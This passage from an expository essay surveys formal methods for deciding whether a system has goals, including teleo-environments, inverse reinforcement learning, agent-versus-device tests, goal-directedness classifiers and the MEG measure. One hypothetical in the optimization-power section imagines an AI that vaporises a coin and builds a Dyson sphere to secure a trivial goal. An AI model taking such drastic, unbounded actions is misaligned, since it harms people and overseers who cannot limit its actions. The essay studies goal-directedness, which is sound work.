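Some later critics think that even Shah conceded too much. *There are no coherence theorems* (2023) points out that theorems like von Neumann and Morgenstern's assume conditions on preferences and derive a utility function from them. Showing that someone who breaks the conditions will choose a strategy worse than another available one takes a separate argument, such as the one about the tickets. Someone who meets the conditions can also be indifferent to an improvement. *Savage Without Monotonicity* (2026) examines Leonard Savage's version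 of the theory, which derives probabilities as well as utilities from preferences, and finds that an option can have the same expected utility as one that improves on it throughout an event that matters. For example, imagine a lottery with infinitely many tickets, where each ticket has probability zero but together they have probability one. Add 1 to the value of the first ticket's prize, a half to the second's, a third to the third's, and so on. Every prize is now better, but the expected value hasn't changed. Real machines are unlikely to meet such lotteries, so arguments based on avoiding losing money still work in practice, but they are less closely tied to the theorems than people often assume.

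### An imagined world with a hidden signal

Shah's construction adjusts only the goals attributed to the system. *Formalising the intentional stance 1* (McGregor, timorl and Virgo, 2025) also lets the observer adjust the attributed beliefs, which is closer to what Dennett had in mind.

They imagine a theorist studying a system, such as a robot, that receives sensor readings and produces actions. The theorist knows the system's whole policy, including how it would respond to sequences of readings it has never received. No real observer knows nearly this much, so more data would not remove any difficulty the theorist still faces.

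The theorist then invents an environment for the robot. Like a real one, it takes in the robot's actions and returns sensor readings. At each step it also produces a signal, hidden from the robot, that marks whether the robot has succeeded. McGregor and colleagues call this a teleo-environment. A policy is optimal for it if no other policy has a higher probability of succeeding at least once. When the robot's policy is optimal, the theorist may treat the teleo-environment as a description of the robot's mind. The environment's responses to actions represent what the robot believes about the world, and the success signal represents what the robot wants.

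The invented environment doesn't have to resemble the real one. We could say that the mouse that always goes left wants cheese and believes it is always on the left, even when it appears to be elsewhere. The mouse that runs from cheese might also want cheese, and believe it is always on the opposite side from where it appears. McGregor and colleagues consider this variety a strength of their approach, because they think there can be several ways to take the intentional stance towards the same system.

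McGregor and colleagues also work out how the attributed beliefs should change as the system gains experience. Suppose a lost hiker radios for help on a set that works nine times in ten but doesn't show whether a call got through. A second call would reach the rescuers only on channel A if the first got through, and only on channel B if it failed. A hiker who needs to get through just once should use channel B, because the second call matters only if the first one failed. The hiker therefore acts as if certain that the first call failed, even though the probability of that was one in ten. They prove that an optimal system can always be credited with beliefs that follow Bayes' rule, the usual rule for learning from evidence, provided that those beliefs also assume at each step that success hasn't happened yet. Alternatively, the theorist can redescribe the goal so that only the first success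 counts, and then ordinary Bayesian beliefs fit the hiker's behaviour equally well.

### Exactly the deterministic policies

Every policy is optimal for some teleo-environment, such as one in which the system fails whatever it does. McGregor and colleagues therefore ask when a teleo-environment specifies a policy, meaning that the policy is the only optimal one, so the attributed beliefs and goal determine everything the system will do. They prove that a policy can be specified in this way if and only if it is deterministic.

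A random policy can't be the only optimal policy. The mouse that heads for the cheese with probability 0.8 behaves like a mouse that picks one of several deterministic policies at random, so its chance of success is a weighted average of theirs. An average can equal the highest possible value only if every number in it does, so if the random policy is optimal, every policy in the mixture is optimal too.

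For a deterministic policy, the theorist can build an environment in which a single wrong move rules out any later success. Suppose that any sensor reading may come up at any step, and that each move brings success with probability one half as long as every move so far has agreed with the policy. A robot that always agrees with the policy is then certain to succeed eventually, while one that makes its first wrong move after two right ones has only a three in four chance. The policy is therefore uniquely optimal, but this description just gives the robot the trivial goal again, along with the belief that it must act exactly as it does or lose any further chance of success.

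Every deterministic policy, including the policy of a rock, has some attribution that specifies it exactly. McGregor and colleagues call this "in a sense a 'no-go theorem'". In the companion paper, *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025), they write that their work "calls into question" whether an experimenter could distinguish agents from non-agents by their behaviour, even in principle.

The theorem rules out any test that checks only whether some attribution fits, but a test could still measure how good an attribution is. McGregor and colleagues acknowledge that their framework lacks Dennett's idea that the intentional stance is much more productive for some systems than for others. They also doubt that it would ever be fruitful to explain a real agent by attributing to it the belief that it must act exactly as it does.

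They suspect that the missing piece involves limited abilities, and the theorem does change when the system has little memory. In a simple version of the absent-minded driver puzzle, a driver must leave the motorway at the second exit, but the exits look alike and he can't remember whether he has already passed one. If he always turns off, he leaves at the first exit, and if he never does, he misses both. If he drives on with probability p at each exit, his chance of getting home is p(1 − p), which is greatest when p is one half. The only best policy for a driver with no memory is therefore a random one, tossing a fair coin at each exit. What a system can do thus affects which behaviour a goal would explain.

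### Liking the left or disliking the right

Engineers met a version of this problem when they tried to infer goals from behaviour. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) characterise all the reward functions for which a given policy is optimal, assuming that the agent behaves optimally and that the observer knows how the environment works. In the simplest case, rewards depend only on the state, such as which square the agent is on, so an action can't be rewarded directly for being the one the policy takes.

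The same behaviour can be optimal under many different reward functions. If a mouse can move to the left or right square of a two-square board on each turn, and always chooses left, its policy is optimal whenever the left square is worth at least as much as the right. The squares could be worth 10 and 0, so that the mouse is drawn to the left, or 0 and −5, so that it is afraid of the right. Both could also be worth 0, because, as The Gradient's *Learning from humans* notes, a reward of zero everywhere makes every policy optimal. To choose among the reward functions that fit, Ng and Russell add their own preference for those under which the observed policy beats the alternatives by a wide margin.

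Some of this freedom is harmless. Adding 5 to every reward on the two-square board, or doubling them all, doesn't change the mouse's preferences. Later researchers showed that watching an agent in varied enough environments can remove most of the remaining freedom, but only if the agent is optimal. For example, a board with a third square could show whether the mouse is drawn to the left or just avoiding the right.

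### Tea every morning

People make mistakes, so anyone inferring what they want from their behaviour must also judge how well they pursue it. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, treat a person as a combination of a reward function and a planner. The planner, which contains all of the person's rationality, biases and errors, turns the reward function into a policy, and an observer sees only that policy.

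Suppose Anna takes tea whenever someone offers her tea or coffee. All of these accounts predict what she does:

| What Anna wants | How she chooses | What she takes |
|---|---|---|
| Tea | Takes the drink she wants more | Tea |
| Coffee | Takes the drink she wants less | Tea |
| Neither | Takes tea, whatever she wants | Tea |
| Coffee | Takes tea, whatever she wants | Tea |

Armstrong and Mindermann prove that for any policy and any reward function, some planner produces that policy when given that reward function. The proof takes one line, because a planner can ignore the rewards and always produce the same policy, as in the last two rows. The second row is more troubling, because any account on which someone pursues a goal with a certain skill has a counterpart on which they have the opposite goal and act against it with the same skill. Both accounts imply the same behaviour in every situation,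 so offering Anna cocoa, or charging her for the tea, cannot show which is right.

Simplicity gives little reason to reject the second row, even if it looks silly. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the rewards, and a program for the mirror image needs only two extra minus signs. The accounts on which Anna wants nothing are even simpler by this measure. Any program that describes her planner and her rewards already contains enough information to compute her policy, and a few more lines turn that policy into an account on which she follows it but wants nothing. So an account of this kind can't be much longer than the shortest account there is.

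A believable account of a human being is probably much longer, because it has to say how large each of the person's biases is. In one experiment that Armstrong and Mindermann cite, thinking about the last digits of their social security number changed how much people would pay for various goods. The effect was apparently larger for chocolate than for wine, and a full account of those people's wants and mistakes would have to include such differences. Armstrong and Mindermann only conjecture that the believable account is longer, since nobody has a formal definition of one. Their other results also depend on an assumption, that the choice of programming language is reasonable.

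This matters to anyone who wants to help Anna, but not to someone who only wants to predict her next drink. If a helper knows nothing about her planner, then for any policy the helper adopts, some reward function that fits her behaviour makes that policy at least half as bad as the worst possible mistake.

We nevertheless judge what other people want and when they make mistakes all the time, and we often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share assumptions about what others are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational, and that these assumptions go beyond both observation and a preference for simple explanations. Dennett's rule that an observer should attribute the beliefs and desires a system ought to have is one such assumption. It rules out the interpretation that Anna wants coffee but always acts to avoid it.

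### Ruling out trivial goals

One response is to penalise complicated goals. If a system sees one of two things at each step, there are more than a million possible sequences of observations after twenty steps, and a trivial goal for an irregular policy may need an entry for each. "Wants cheese" is much shorter. But the penalty doesn't rule out the trivial goals of the mouse that always goes left or Shah's agent that prefers the letter A, because those goals are even shorter. The penalty also works only if the observer has fixed in advance how rational the system is, because otherwise Anna's mirror image is almost as simple a description as Anna.

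An investigator can rule out "go left" as the mouse's goal by restricting which variables a goal may mention, as MacDermott and colleagues do in their measure of goal-directedness. For example, a goal may refer to whether the mouse gets the cheese but not to which way it moves. To choose the variables, the investigator needs some idea of what the system might care about. A restriction that excludes movement would miss a dancer's goal, because her goal concerns her own movements.

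It also helps to compare the goal with a rival explanation, such as a table of responses, and accept the goal only if it explains the behaviour better. Dennett dismissed the lectern this way. The rock fails the comparison too, even though McGregor and colleagues' theorem assigns it a goal and a set of beliefs.

Finally, the experimenter can change the conditions. A trivial goal constructed from a record of past behaviour gives no prediction for a new situation, whereas a more substantial goal gives one that could turn out to be wrong. If the experimenter rebuilds the board so that stepping left moves the mouse right, a mouse that liked the left-hand square should start stepping right once it discovers the change, while a mouse that just steps left will keep doing so.

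## When does a goal explain behaviour better than a table of responses?

A goal explains behaviour better than a table of responses when it is shorter to state and predicts about as well. A table of a strong chess player's replies to every possible position would be too long to write out, whereas "wants to checkmate the opponent" takes a few words, and anyone who can work out good moves can predict a lot from it. For a door that swings shut when released, the table is as short as any goal. In *Agents and Devices*, Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018) use this comparison to calculate the probability that a system is an agent, which a goal describes better, rather than a device, which a direct account of its responses describes better.

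If we say that a falling stone wants to reach the ground, we still have to explain why it follows a parabola, so it is easier to use Newton's laws. A thermostat can be described about equally well either way, because "start heating if the room is colder than the setting" is about as short as "keep the room close to the setting". The third example is the policy network of AlphaGo, DeepMind's go program. The network picks a move for each board position without looking ahead, so it only reacts. But a direct description of its reactions would consist mostly of a long list of apparently arbitrary numbers, and "wants to win at go" is much shorter. A system can therefore count as an agent on this test even if nothing inside it plans.

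### Weighing the two descriptions

In Orseau and colleagues' account, an observer describes a device by writing down its policy directly, as a rule that gives the probability of each output given what the system has observed and done so far. To describe an agent, the observer specifies its goal as a utility function, along with an environment, and derives the policy that would maximise that utility there.

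The observer doesn't know which device or which goal to suppose, so they consider many of each and give every one a prior probability, or weight. The probability of the record on each side is then a weighted average:

P(record | device) = Σ w(d) × P(record | d), over all devices d

P(record | agent) = Σ w(u) × P(record | u), over all utility functions u

The observer starts out thinking "agent" and "device" equally likely, so Bayes' rule gives

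P(agent | record) = P(record | agent) / [P(record | agent) + P(record | device)].

In the most general version, the weights favour simple descriptions. A description ℓ bits long gets a weight of 2^−ℓ, so each extra bit halves the weight. A complicated device that fits the record perfectly can therefore score lower than a simple goal that fits it fairly well.

Real agents make mistakes, so Orseau and colleagues suppose that an agent takes one of the best available actions with probability 1 − ε and some other action with probability ε. The observer doesn't know the error rate ε, so it averages over every value from 0 to 1.

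### A triangle among balloons

They tried the test on a gridworld in which a triangle moves among walls and four coloured balloons. An experimenter chooses the triangle's moves, so the only question is how best to describe its path. There are four possible goals for an agent, one for each balloon. A device's response depends only on its last move and what is directly in front of it, which could be a wall, an empty cell or a balloon of one of the four colours. That makes 24 possible situations and about 280 trillion possible tables of responses.

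The device explanation in effect learns its table from the moves observed so far. The first time a situation comes up, each of the four moves has probability 1/4. If the triangle makes the same move every time, the probability of that move rises to 2/5 on the second occasion, then 3/6, then 4/7. The device explanation therefore soon predicts repetitive behaviour well, but in each new situation it gives the triangle's move a probability of only 1/4.

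These are the verdicts, with approximate odds calculated from the likelihoods in the paper:

| What the triangle did | Better description | Odds |
|---|---|---|
| Ran in circles for 25 steps | Device | Nearly 300 million to 1 |
| Went straight to the magenta balloon | Agent | 940 to 1 |
| Took 66 steps to reach the blue balloon, when 36 would do | Agent | 98,000 to 1 |
| Turned whenever it met a wall | Device | At least 30 million to 1 |
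| Headed for the magenta balloon, then for the green one | Agent | 700 trillion to 1 |
| Moved at random for 100 steps | Device | 12 to 1 |

(The published figures for the wall-following trial don't quite agree with each other, but they all favour the device by a huge margin.)

The triangle that wandered to the blue balloon got higher odds of being an agent than the one that went straight to the magenta balloon. The wandering triangle was less efficient, but its much longer track provided more evidence. The odds therefore don't measure how strongly a system pursues its goal, which MacDermott and colleagues do try to measure.

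The trial in which the goal changes shows most clearly that the verdict depends on the observer's idea of an agent. If an agent must keep the same goal throughout, the triangle's track favours the device explanation by about a trillion to 1, because it is a very inefficient route to any single balloon. Orseau and colleagues got the opposite verdict from the same track by letting agents occasionally switch goals, with a probability of 1/(t + 1) at step t. They allowed this because psychologists had pointed out that people often change goals partway through.

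Neither the devices nor the agents explain the random track well. Giving each move a probability of 1/4 would have predicted the track about 20 times better than the devices did and 240 times better than the agents did. The test labels the track "device" only because it has no third option.

### A walker in a corridor

A made-up example shows where such odds come from. A corridor has 17 cells in a row, with a goal in the sixth. A walker steps towards the goal from each of the other 16 cells and stops when it gets there.

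A table of responses has to say "left" or "right" for each of the 16 cells, which takes 16 bits. If all 65,536 possible tables are equally likely, the right one has a probability of 1/65,536. The goal could be any of 17 cells, so naming it takes about 4.1 bits. If the walker takes each step correctly with probability 0.95, it takes all 16 correctly with probability 0.95^16, or about 0.44, which adds about 1.2 bits. The goal costs about 5.3 bits in total, and the odds in favour of "agent" are

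(0.95^16 / 17) ÷ (1 / 65,536) ≈ 1,700 to 1.

If the goal is at the right-hand end instead, none of the numbers change, so the odds are still 1,700 to 1. But this walker always goes right, and "always go right" describes it as briefly as a goal does, so it seems rash to be so confident that it has one. The odds favour "agent" so strongly only because we made every table equally improbable, including the one that lists "right" 16 times.

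Suppose another observer gives half of the devices' prior probability to two simple rules, "always go left" and "always go right", and divides the other half among the tables. "Always go right" then gets a quarter of the devices' prior probability, and the odds become about 10 to 1 in favour of "device". If the goal is back in the sixth cell, neither simple rule fits, and this observer's odds are about 3,400 to 1 in favour of "agent".

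A third observer might consider only devices that go right until they reach a certain cell and go left if they are past it. There is one such rule for each of the 17 cells, so choosing a rule takes exactly as many bits as choosing a goal. If the observer allows these devices the same mistakes as the agents, the odds between device and agent are even wherever the goal is. The walker's goal and its rule then contain the same information, as the thermostat's do.

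Explaining the walker's behaviour by its goal would have a clearer advantage in a maze where the walker must sometimes move away from the goal to get round a wall. A rule that only compares the walker's position with the goal would fail there, so a description of the walker as a device would need to include a long list of turns or some way of planning a route. A description of the walker as an agent already assumes that it can plan, so it doesn't have to specify how.

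Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, raise two objections to this test. One is that very simple behaviour leaves nothing to compress. If a walker starts in the middle of a three-cell corridor, it takes one bit to specify which way it goes and one bit to specify which end it wants to reach, so the test can't recognise the walker as an agent even if it is one.

They also object that the test uses only what a system actually does, so an accidentally good fit may count as a goal. Their example is a rock that happens to be exactly the right size to block a pipe. The rock is perfect for reducing the flow of water, but would do nothing different if the pipe were wider. A sensible choice of devices would probably help here, since "stays where it is" is at least as short as "wants to block the pipe". The objection is more serious for a system with complicated responses that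 happen to suit some simple goal.

### Which rewards would produce this policy?

The balloon trials needed a list of possible goals. *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (Xu and Rivera, 2024) instead tests whether a policy is near-optimal for many reward functions, especially sparse ones, which give a reward in only a few places. The method first appeared in a post, *Measuring Coherence of Policies in Toy Environments* (Xu, Ngo and Soto, 2024).

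They compare three ways of producing a policy. The first chooses an action at random for every state. The second gives every state or move a random reward and then finds a policy that is near-optimal for those rewards. The third does the same with sparse rewards, which they use as a stand-in for simplicity because a sparse reward function has fewer numbers to specify. Sparse rewards should also favour policies that look far ahead, since the rewards may be many steps away.

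A policy's goal-directedness is the ratio of its probabilities under two of these methods, for example

G(π) = P(π | sparse rewards) / P(π | random actions).

If exactly one cell in the corridor carries a reward, the walker's policy has a probability of 1/17 under the first method in this ratio and 1/65,536 under the second, so G is about 3,900. This is higher than the earlier 1,700 because this calculation makes no allowance for mistakes.

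Nobody can list every reward function in a larger world, so Xu and Rivera estimate the ratio. They generate equal numbers of policies by two methods and train a classifier, a program that sorts examples into categories, to tell which method produced each policy. If the classifier gives a probability p that a policy came from sparse rewards, then G = p / (1 − p). For example, a probability of 0.9 gives G = 9.

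Xu and Rivera's first experiment used 10,000 small environments, each with ten states and four actions. Every action had a fixed result, and every state had an action that left the system in that state. The best clue to how a policy had been made was how often it stayed in the same state, followed by how many other states it could reach from those it visited. Policies made for rewards stayed put less often and could reach more states, as Xu and Rivera had expected from earlier theory.

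The classifiers could not distinguish policies made for sparse rewards from those made for dense rewards. The method also worked poorly when actions led to random states. The optimal policies for different rewards were then spread almost evenly over all possible policies, so being optimal for some reward hardly distinguished a policy from a random one.

### A taxi that drives the wrong way

Xu and Rivera then used Taxi, a simple game in which a taxi collects a passenger and delivers them. They trained 50 policies on sparse rewards, in 1 per cent of the states, and 50 on rewards in every state. Their classifiers learned to tell the two groups apart, but it was less clear whether the classifiers were detecting goals.

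Policies trained to deliver taxi passengers looked more like policies trained with rewards everywhere than like those trained with sparse rewards, even though delivering passengers seems an obvious goal. Xu and Rivera suggest this is because a taxi can deliver its passenger only once, whereas the policies trained on random sparse rewards could collect the same reward repeatedly.

In another test, Xu and Rivera took competent taxi policies and changed 70 to 80 of their actions so that the taxi got stuck in loops. The ratings stayed roughly the same. They then swapped all the actions in pairs, so that the taxi would drive north instead of south and try to drop off a passenger instead of picking one up. The ratings still didn't change. They conclude that the classifiers were probably responding to something else, such as how often a policy stayed in the same state.

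*Measuring Coherence and Goal-Directedness in RL Policies*, an earlier post from the same project, had reported more encouraging results. It used slightly different training rewards and reported ratings that matched intuition, including for scrambled policies. But the ratings of ordinary taxi policies began to fall after about 10,000 rounds of training, and it is unlikely that more training made those policies less goal-directed.

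In the last experiment, Xu and Rivera trained copies of Llama-2-7B, a language model from Meta, on worked maths problems. Some copies received feedback on every token (a word or part of a word), and others on only one or ten random tokens in each sequence. The researchers then applied a classifier to the models' internal activity, so the experiment did not test behaviour alone. The classifier generalised to models trained on a second set of maths problems, rating the one-token models as the most sparsely trained, followed by the ten-token models and then the rest.

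This shows that sparse training leaves a detectable trace, but not that it gives a model a goal. If the tokens are chosen at random, both kinds of feedback push the model, on average, towards predicting the text of the solutions. Rajcic and Søgaard also doubt that anyone can identify goals from a model's internals in this way. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, but a classifier given the networks' raw weights could not be used to determine which task a network had learned. Xu and Rivera's classifier used activity rather than weights, so the two results don't contradict each other.

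### The choice of language

Counting bits requires a language to write the descriptions in. In the most general version of Orseau and colleagues' test, a device can be any computer program, and some programs contain a planner that takes a goal and works out the best moves. An observer can therefore describe any agent as a device by writing down its goal and a planner. The length of the planner limits how much shorter the agent description can be, however long the record. An observer can also describe any device as an agent with the trivial goal "act exactly as this device acts", which is only slightly longer than the description of the device itself.

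The length of the planner depends on the language. If the language has a built-in command for planning, the planner takes only a few bits, and an agent has little advantage over the matching device. Planners are also short because program length doesn't include running time. A program that searches every possible game of go is quite short, although no computer could finish running it.

Orseau and colleagues therefore consider penalising devices for computing time as well. But they still don't penalise agents for the computing time spent on planning, so everything may now look like an agent. To compensate, they suggest doubling the penalty for a goal's length, which gives a goal of length ℓ a weight of 2^−2ℓ. They offer this only as an example, and it is hard to see why two would be the right factor.

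Kosoy (2023) proposes a related measure of agency in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*. As Xu and Rivera summarise it, the observer picks a goal, finds the shortest policy that achieves it at least as well as the observed one, and subtracts the length of the goal from the length of that policy. The score is the largest difference that any goal gives. For the walker that always goes right, the goal of reaching the end of the corridor gives only a small difference, because a very short policy does just as well. But finding the score requires searching every possible goal, and the lengths still depend on the language used to describe policies and goals.

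*A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) points out that choosing a reference machine, the idealised computer that runs the descriptions, amounts to choosing how to encode them. It suggests that people may agree more easily on a natural encoding than on a natural machine. In the corridor, the encoding determines whether "always go right" has a short name or has to be spelled out cell by cell.

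The choice of machine matters less for prediction as data accumulate. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, explain that changing the machine alters the length of the shortest description by at most a constant, and so adds only a limited number of errors. But "always go right" and "wants to reach the right-hand end" fit equally well however often the walker goes right, so the odds between them remain those set by the priors.

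Legg and Hutter proposed measuring a policy's intelligence by averaging its rewards over all computable environments, giving more weight to those with shorter descriptions. Leike and Hutter found that by choosing the language of these descriptions, they could bring any computable policy arbitrarily close to the highest possible score, and AIXI, a theoretical agent designed to score highest, arbitrarily close to the lowest. One of their constructions gives most of the weight to an environment where any departure from a chosen policy permanently ends all reward. These languages are contrived, and the result concerns intelligence rather than the choice between agent and device, but it shows how heavily a measure based on description length can depend on the language.

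McGregor and colleagues object that Orseau and colleagues' test assumes well-defined classes of agents and non-agents. This is a serious problem for anyone who hopes to use the test to define what an agent is, but it matters less to someone who only wants to predict what the triangle will do. They can list the balloons and the response tables before the triangle moves, then see whether "it wants the magenta balloon" predicts its next step better than the tables do.

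## How can the strength of goal pursuit be measured?

One way to measure how strongly a system pursues a goal is to work out how unlikely its success would be if it weren't pursuing the goal. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of advanced AI, turned this idea into a number in *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008). An observer ranks the possible outcomes by how much the system is supposed to favour them, then counts how many are at least as good as the one it reached. If k of the n outcomes are, then

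optimization power = log₂(n / k) bits.

*Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023) gives the example of a system that reaches the second-best of eight outcomes. Two of the eight are at least that good, so its optimization power is log₂(8 / 2) = 2 bits. If some outcomes are more likely than others, the observer can replace the fraction of outcomes that are at least as good, here 2/8, with the probability of doing at least this well by default. A 20-bit result would happen by default about once in a million times, so it is usually strong evidence that something was steering towards it.

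The ranking can't be invented to fit the outcome. If someone flips a coin 30 times and gets a jumbled sequence of heads and tails, a mind that wanted that exact sequence would have exerted 30 bits of optimization power. But it also takes 30 bits to say which sequence the mind wanted, so an observer gains nothing by supposing that the mind exists. Yudkowsky would take the intentional stance only when describing a system's preferences and power shortens the whole description of events.

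### A coin and a Dyson sphere

Commenters on *Measuring Optimization Power* raised several objections. One commenter imagined an AI whose only goal is that a certain coin not come up heads on its next flip. The AI vaporises the coin, then builds a Dyson sphere (a vast structure that collects a star's energy) to power a search of the universe for any sign that it was tricked. It scores only about 1 bit, because a coin fails to come up heads about half the time anyway.

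Another reader compared two tasks that each require writing ten million binary digits. In the first, neighbouring digits must never differ, so the only correct answers are all ones and all zeros. In the second, the digits must form an audio file of a pleasant song, which allows far more correct answers. The first task is therefore worth more bits, although a few lines of code can do it and composing a song seems much harder. Yudkowsky replied that the first task looks easy only to someone who has seen the pattern, and that a system trying answers at random would find it harder than the second. His measure depends on how small the set of correct answers is, not on how much effort it takes to find one.

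A third objection is that an observer needs to know how likely the behaviour would be if the system had the goal, as well as how likely it would be by default. For example, a 10-bit result has only a one in 1,024 chance of happening by default, but if any system with the goal would have managed at least 100 bits, the result is evidence that no such system was at work.

Optimization power also depends only on the order of the outcomes. Reaching the second-best of three outcomes counts the same whether it is almost as good as the best or barely better than the worst. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* tries to account for these differences with a score that doesn't change if someone doubles every utility or adds a constant to them all. The post considers measuring every utility from the worst outcome, which meets that requirement, but anyone could then reduce a system's score as far as they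 liked by adding a much worse outcome that never happens.

### The most random mouse that does as well

Maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), which MacDermott and colleagues proposed, avoids these problems by measuring how well a goal predicts what a system does. Knowing that a mouse wants cheese isn't enough to predict its behaviour, because the mouse may be bad at getting it. MacDermott and colleagues therefore consider every level of average utility that some policy could attain. For each level, they take the policy that attains it with the highest entropy, a standard measure of unpredictability. This gives a range of model mice, from the worst at getting cheese to the best, that differ only in how well they do. Choosing the most unpredictable policy avoids extra assumptions, such as that the mouse is better at finding cheese on one side.

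They then pick the model that best predicts the observed policy, and subtract the accuracy of a uniform guess, which gives every option the same probability. In symbols,

MEG(π) = max over m of E_π [ Σ ( log m(d | s) − log(1/n) ) ].

Here π is the observed policy, m is one of the model policies, and m(d | s) is the probability that m gives to the system's decision d in situation s. The sum covers all decisions in one run of the task, n is the number of options at each decision, and E_π is the average over the situations and decisions that π produces.

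Consider the mouse that goes to the cheese with probability 0.8, so that its average utility is 0.6. Other policies attain 0.6 too. For example, a mouse could always go to cheese on the left but go to cheese on the right only six times in ten. The most random policy at this level has a probability of 0.8 on both sides, which is exactly how our mouse behaves. The average log probability that this model gives to the mouse's moves is

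0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2 ≈ −0.50.

A uniform guess gets ln 0.5 ≈ −0.69, so the mouse's MEG is −0.50 − (−0.69) = 0.19. The unit is the nat, the counterpart of the bit for natural logarithms, and is worth about 1.44 bits. The same calculation gives the scores of other mice:

| Probability of going to the cheese | Average utility | MEG (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.69 |
| 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.37 |
| 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.19 |
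| 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.02 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.2 | −0.6 | 0.19 |
| 0 | −1 | 0.69 |

The mouse that is better on the left also scores 0.19. It is easier to predict than our mouse, but wanting cheese doesn't explain why it is better on one side. The mouse that always goes left is perfectly predictable but scores 0. The cheese is on the left only half the time, so a model that assumes the mouse wants cheese predicts its moves no better than a coin flip.

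In fully observable gridworlds, MacDermott and colleagues prove that there is exactly one most random policy for each level of success. When there is only one decision, the model chooses each option with a probability proportional to exp(β × the utility it leads to). β measures how consistently the model pursues the goal. At β = 0 it chooses at random, a very large β makes it nearly perfect, and a negative β makes it work against the goal. Our mouse has β = ln 2. To find the best β, a computer can raise it when the real system gets more utility than the model and lower it when the system gets less. For longer tasks, the calculation also counts what each option makes possible later.

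Dennett did not specify what the intentional stance must predict better than, and MEG compares its predictions with chance. A thermostat that heats exactly when the room is too cold can therefore get the highest possible score for keeping the room near its setting, even though a one-line rule predicts its behaviour just as well. The agent-or-device test, unlike MEG, compares the goal with such a rule. Xu and Rivera sometimes use chance as the baseline too, but with many random rewards at once, while MEG can test one suspected goal.

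### A mouse that flees the cheese

MacDermott and colleagues prove that adding a constant to a utility function or multiplying it by any nonzero number doesn't change MEG. Some earlier methods don't have this property. If cheese is worth +1 and no cheese −1, a model with β fixed at 1 predicts that the mouse will go to the cheese with probability 0.88. Doubling both values raises the prediction to 0.98, and a mouse that never misses appears to want the cheese more. MEG avoids this because the best β halves.

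The multiplier can also be negative, so "get the cheese" and "avoid the cheese" give every policy the same score. The mouse that always flees the cheese therefore scores 0.69, the same as the mouse that always gets it. This is the right result if we want to know whether a mouse's record with cheese is an accident, because never getting the cheese is as unlikely by luck as always getting it. But it would be misleading to report that the fleeing mouse is strongly directed at getting cheese. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that anyone who objects can make the score negative when a system does worse than random. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) uses a signed measure of this kind, on which 0 means random performance and 1 means full goal-directedness.

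MEG is never below zero, and its upper limit is the sum of the logarithms of the number of options at each decision. For one choice between two moves, the limit is ln 2, or 0.69. For ten choices among four moves, it is 10 × ln 4, or about 13.9. A policy reaches the limit if it is the only optimal policy or the only worst one. If two moves are tied for best in a single choice among four, the best model divides its probability between them, and a mouse that takes one of them scores ln 4 − ln 2, or 0.69, instead of the limit of 1.39.

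A long task can therefore yield a higher score than a short one, so comparing scores across tasks is risky. Repeating the same task doesn't raise the score, because MEG is an average over runs. By contrast, the odds that Orseau and colleagues calculated for their triangle grew with the length of its track.

### No cheese, a stone and a black hole

MacDermott and colleagues prove that a system always scores zero for a goal it can't influence. Suppose a mouse goes right on sunny days and left on cloudy ones. Its moves match the weather, but we wouldn't say it is trying to make the sun shine. The weather is the same whatever the mouse does, so only one level of success is attainable. The most random way to attain it is to flip a coin, which predicts the mouse's moves no better than a uniform guess.

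Rajcic and Søgaard argue that cases like this are a problem for the definition. In one of their examples, the board contains no cheese. Every way of moving is then equally good for getting cheese, so wandering at random is optimal, and they conclude that any agent counts as goal-directed towards anything outside its influence. In another, a stone that can't move replaces the mouse. In a third, a black hole replaces the cheese, and the mouse falls into it whichever way it goes.

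Their conclusion doesn't follow from the formula. MEG measures how much better a goal predicts a policy's behaviour than chance does, so a goal that every policy satisfies equally well gives a score of zero, even if the policy is optimal. All three cases score zero for this reason. Rajcic and Søgaard accept that the theorem may cover the stone, but they think the black hole depends on what we mean by affecting the outcome, since the mouse's choices lead to different states. This matters for whether the theorem applies, because its condition is about which arrows the causal diagram contains, but it doesn't change the score. As long as the goal concerns only whether the mouse ends up in the hole, all policies do equally well, and the only model left is the coin flip.

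Rajcic and Søgaard make a better objection in a footnote. On a board without cheese, zero is also the highest score that any behaviour could get, so it can't show that the mouse isn't after cheese. MacDermott and colleagues would agree, since they say that MEG measures the evidence that a set of variables provides, and that "a lack of evidence does not necessarily mean a lack of goal-directedness". If zero means "no evidence", it is the right score for the mouse at the black hole, because the mouse would end up there whether or not it wanted to fall in, and an experimenter would need a different board to find out which.

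A mouse that sniffs at every corner of the empty board is behaving like the cat at the empty mousehole, and its behaviour is evidence that it wants something. MEG misses this evidence if cheese is impossible in the causal model. If the experimenter uses a range of boards, some with cheese, a mouse that searches well will find the cheese more often than one that wanders, and its MEG score will rise above zero.

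The stone can't score above zero in any experiment, even on a different board, because it has only one option and the logarithm of 1 is zero. Most people would say that the stone has no goal. A score of zero doesn't support that claim, which is stronger than saying we have no evidence of a goal. We believe the stone has no goal because of what we know about stones.

### When nobody knows the goal

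MacDermott and colleagues extend MEG to cases like the content recommender, where the investigator has no specific goal to test. The investigator chooses some target variables, such as the users' preferences, and takes the system's highest score for any utility function over them. If the only target is whether the mouse gets the cheese, there are just three really different utility functions: one favours getting it, one favours not getting it, and one is indifferent.

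For a system that follows instructions, the targets should include the instruction. Suppose a robot hears "red" or "blue" equally often and always fetches the ball of that colour. If the investigator records only which ball it fetches, no preference between the balls predicts its choices better than chance, so the robot scores 0. If the investigator also records the instruction, the goal of fetching the requested ball predicts every choice, and the robot scores 0.69.

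The targets should not include the system's own actions, because any deterministic policy could then get the highest possible score for a trivial goal. MacDermott and colleagues point out that measuring how strongly a language model is directed at the text it writes would therefore tell us little. But if the targets leave out something the system is strongly directed at, its score will be misleadingly low. The level of detail matters too. A mouse that only likes blue cheese may seem only weakly directed at cheese if we don't record the kind of cheese.

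### When a means looks like an end

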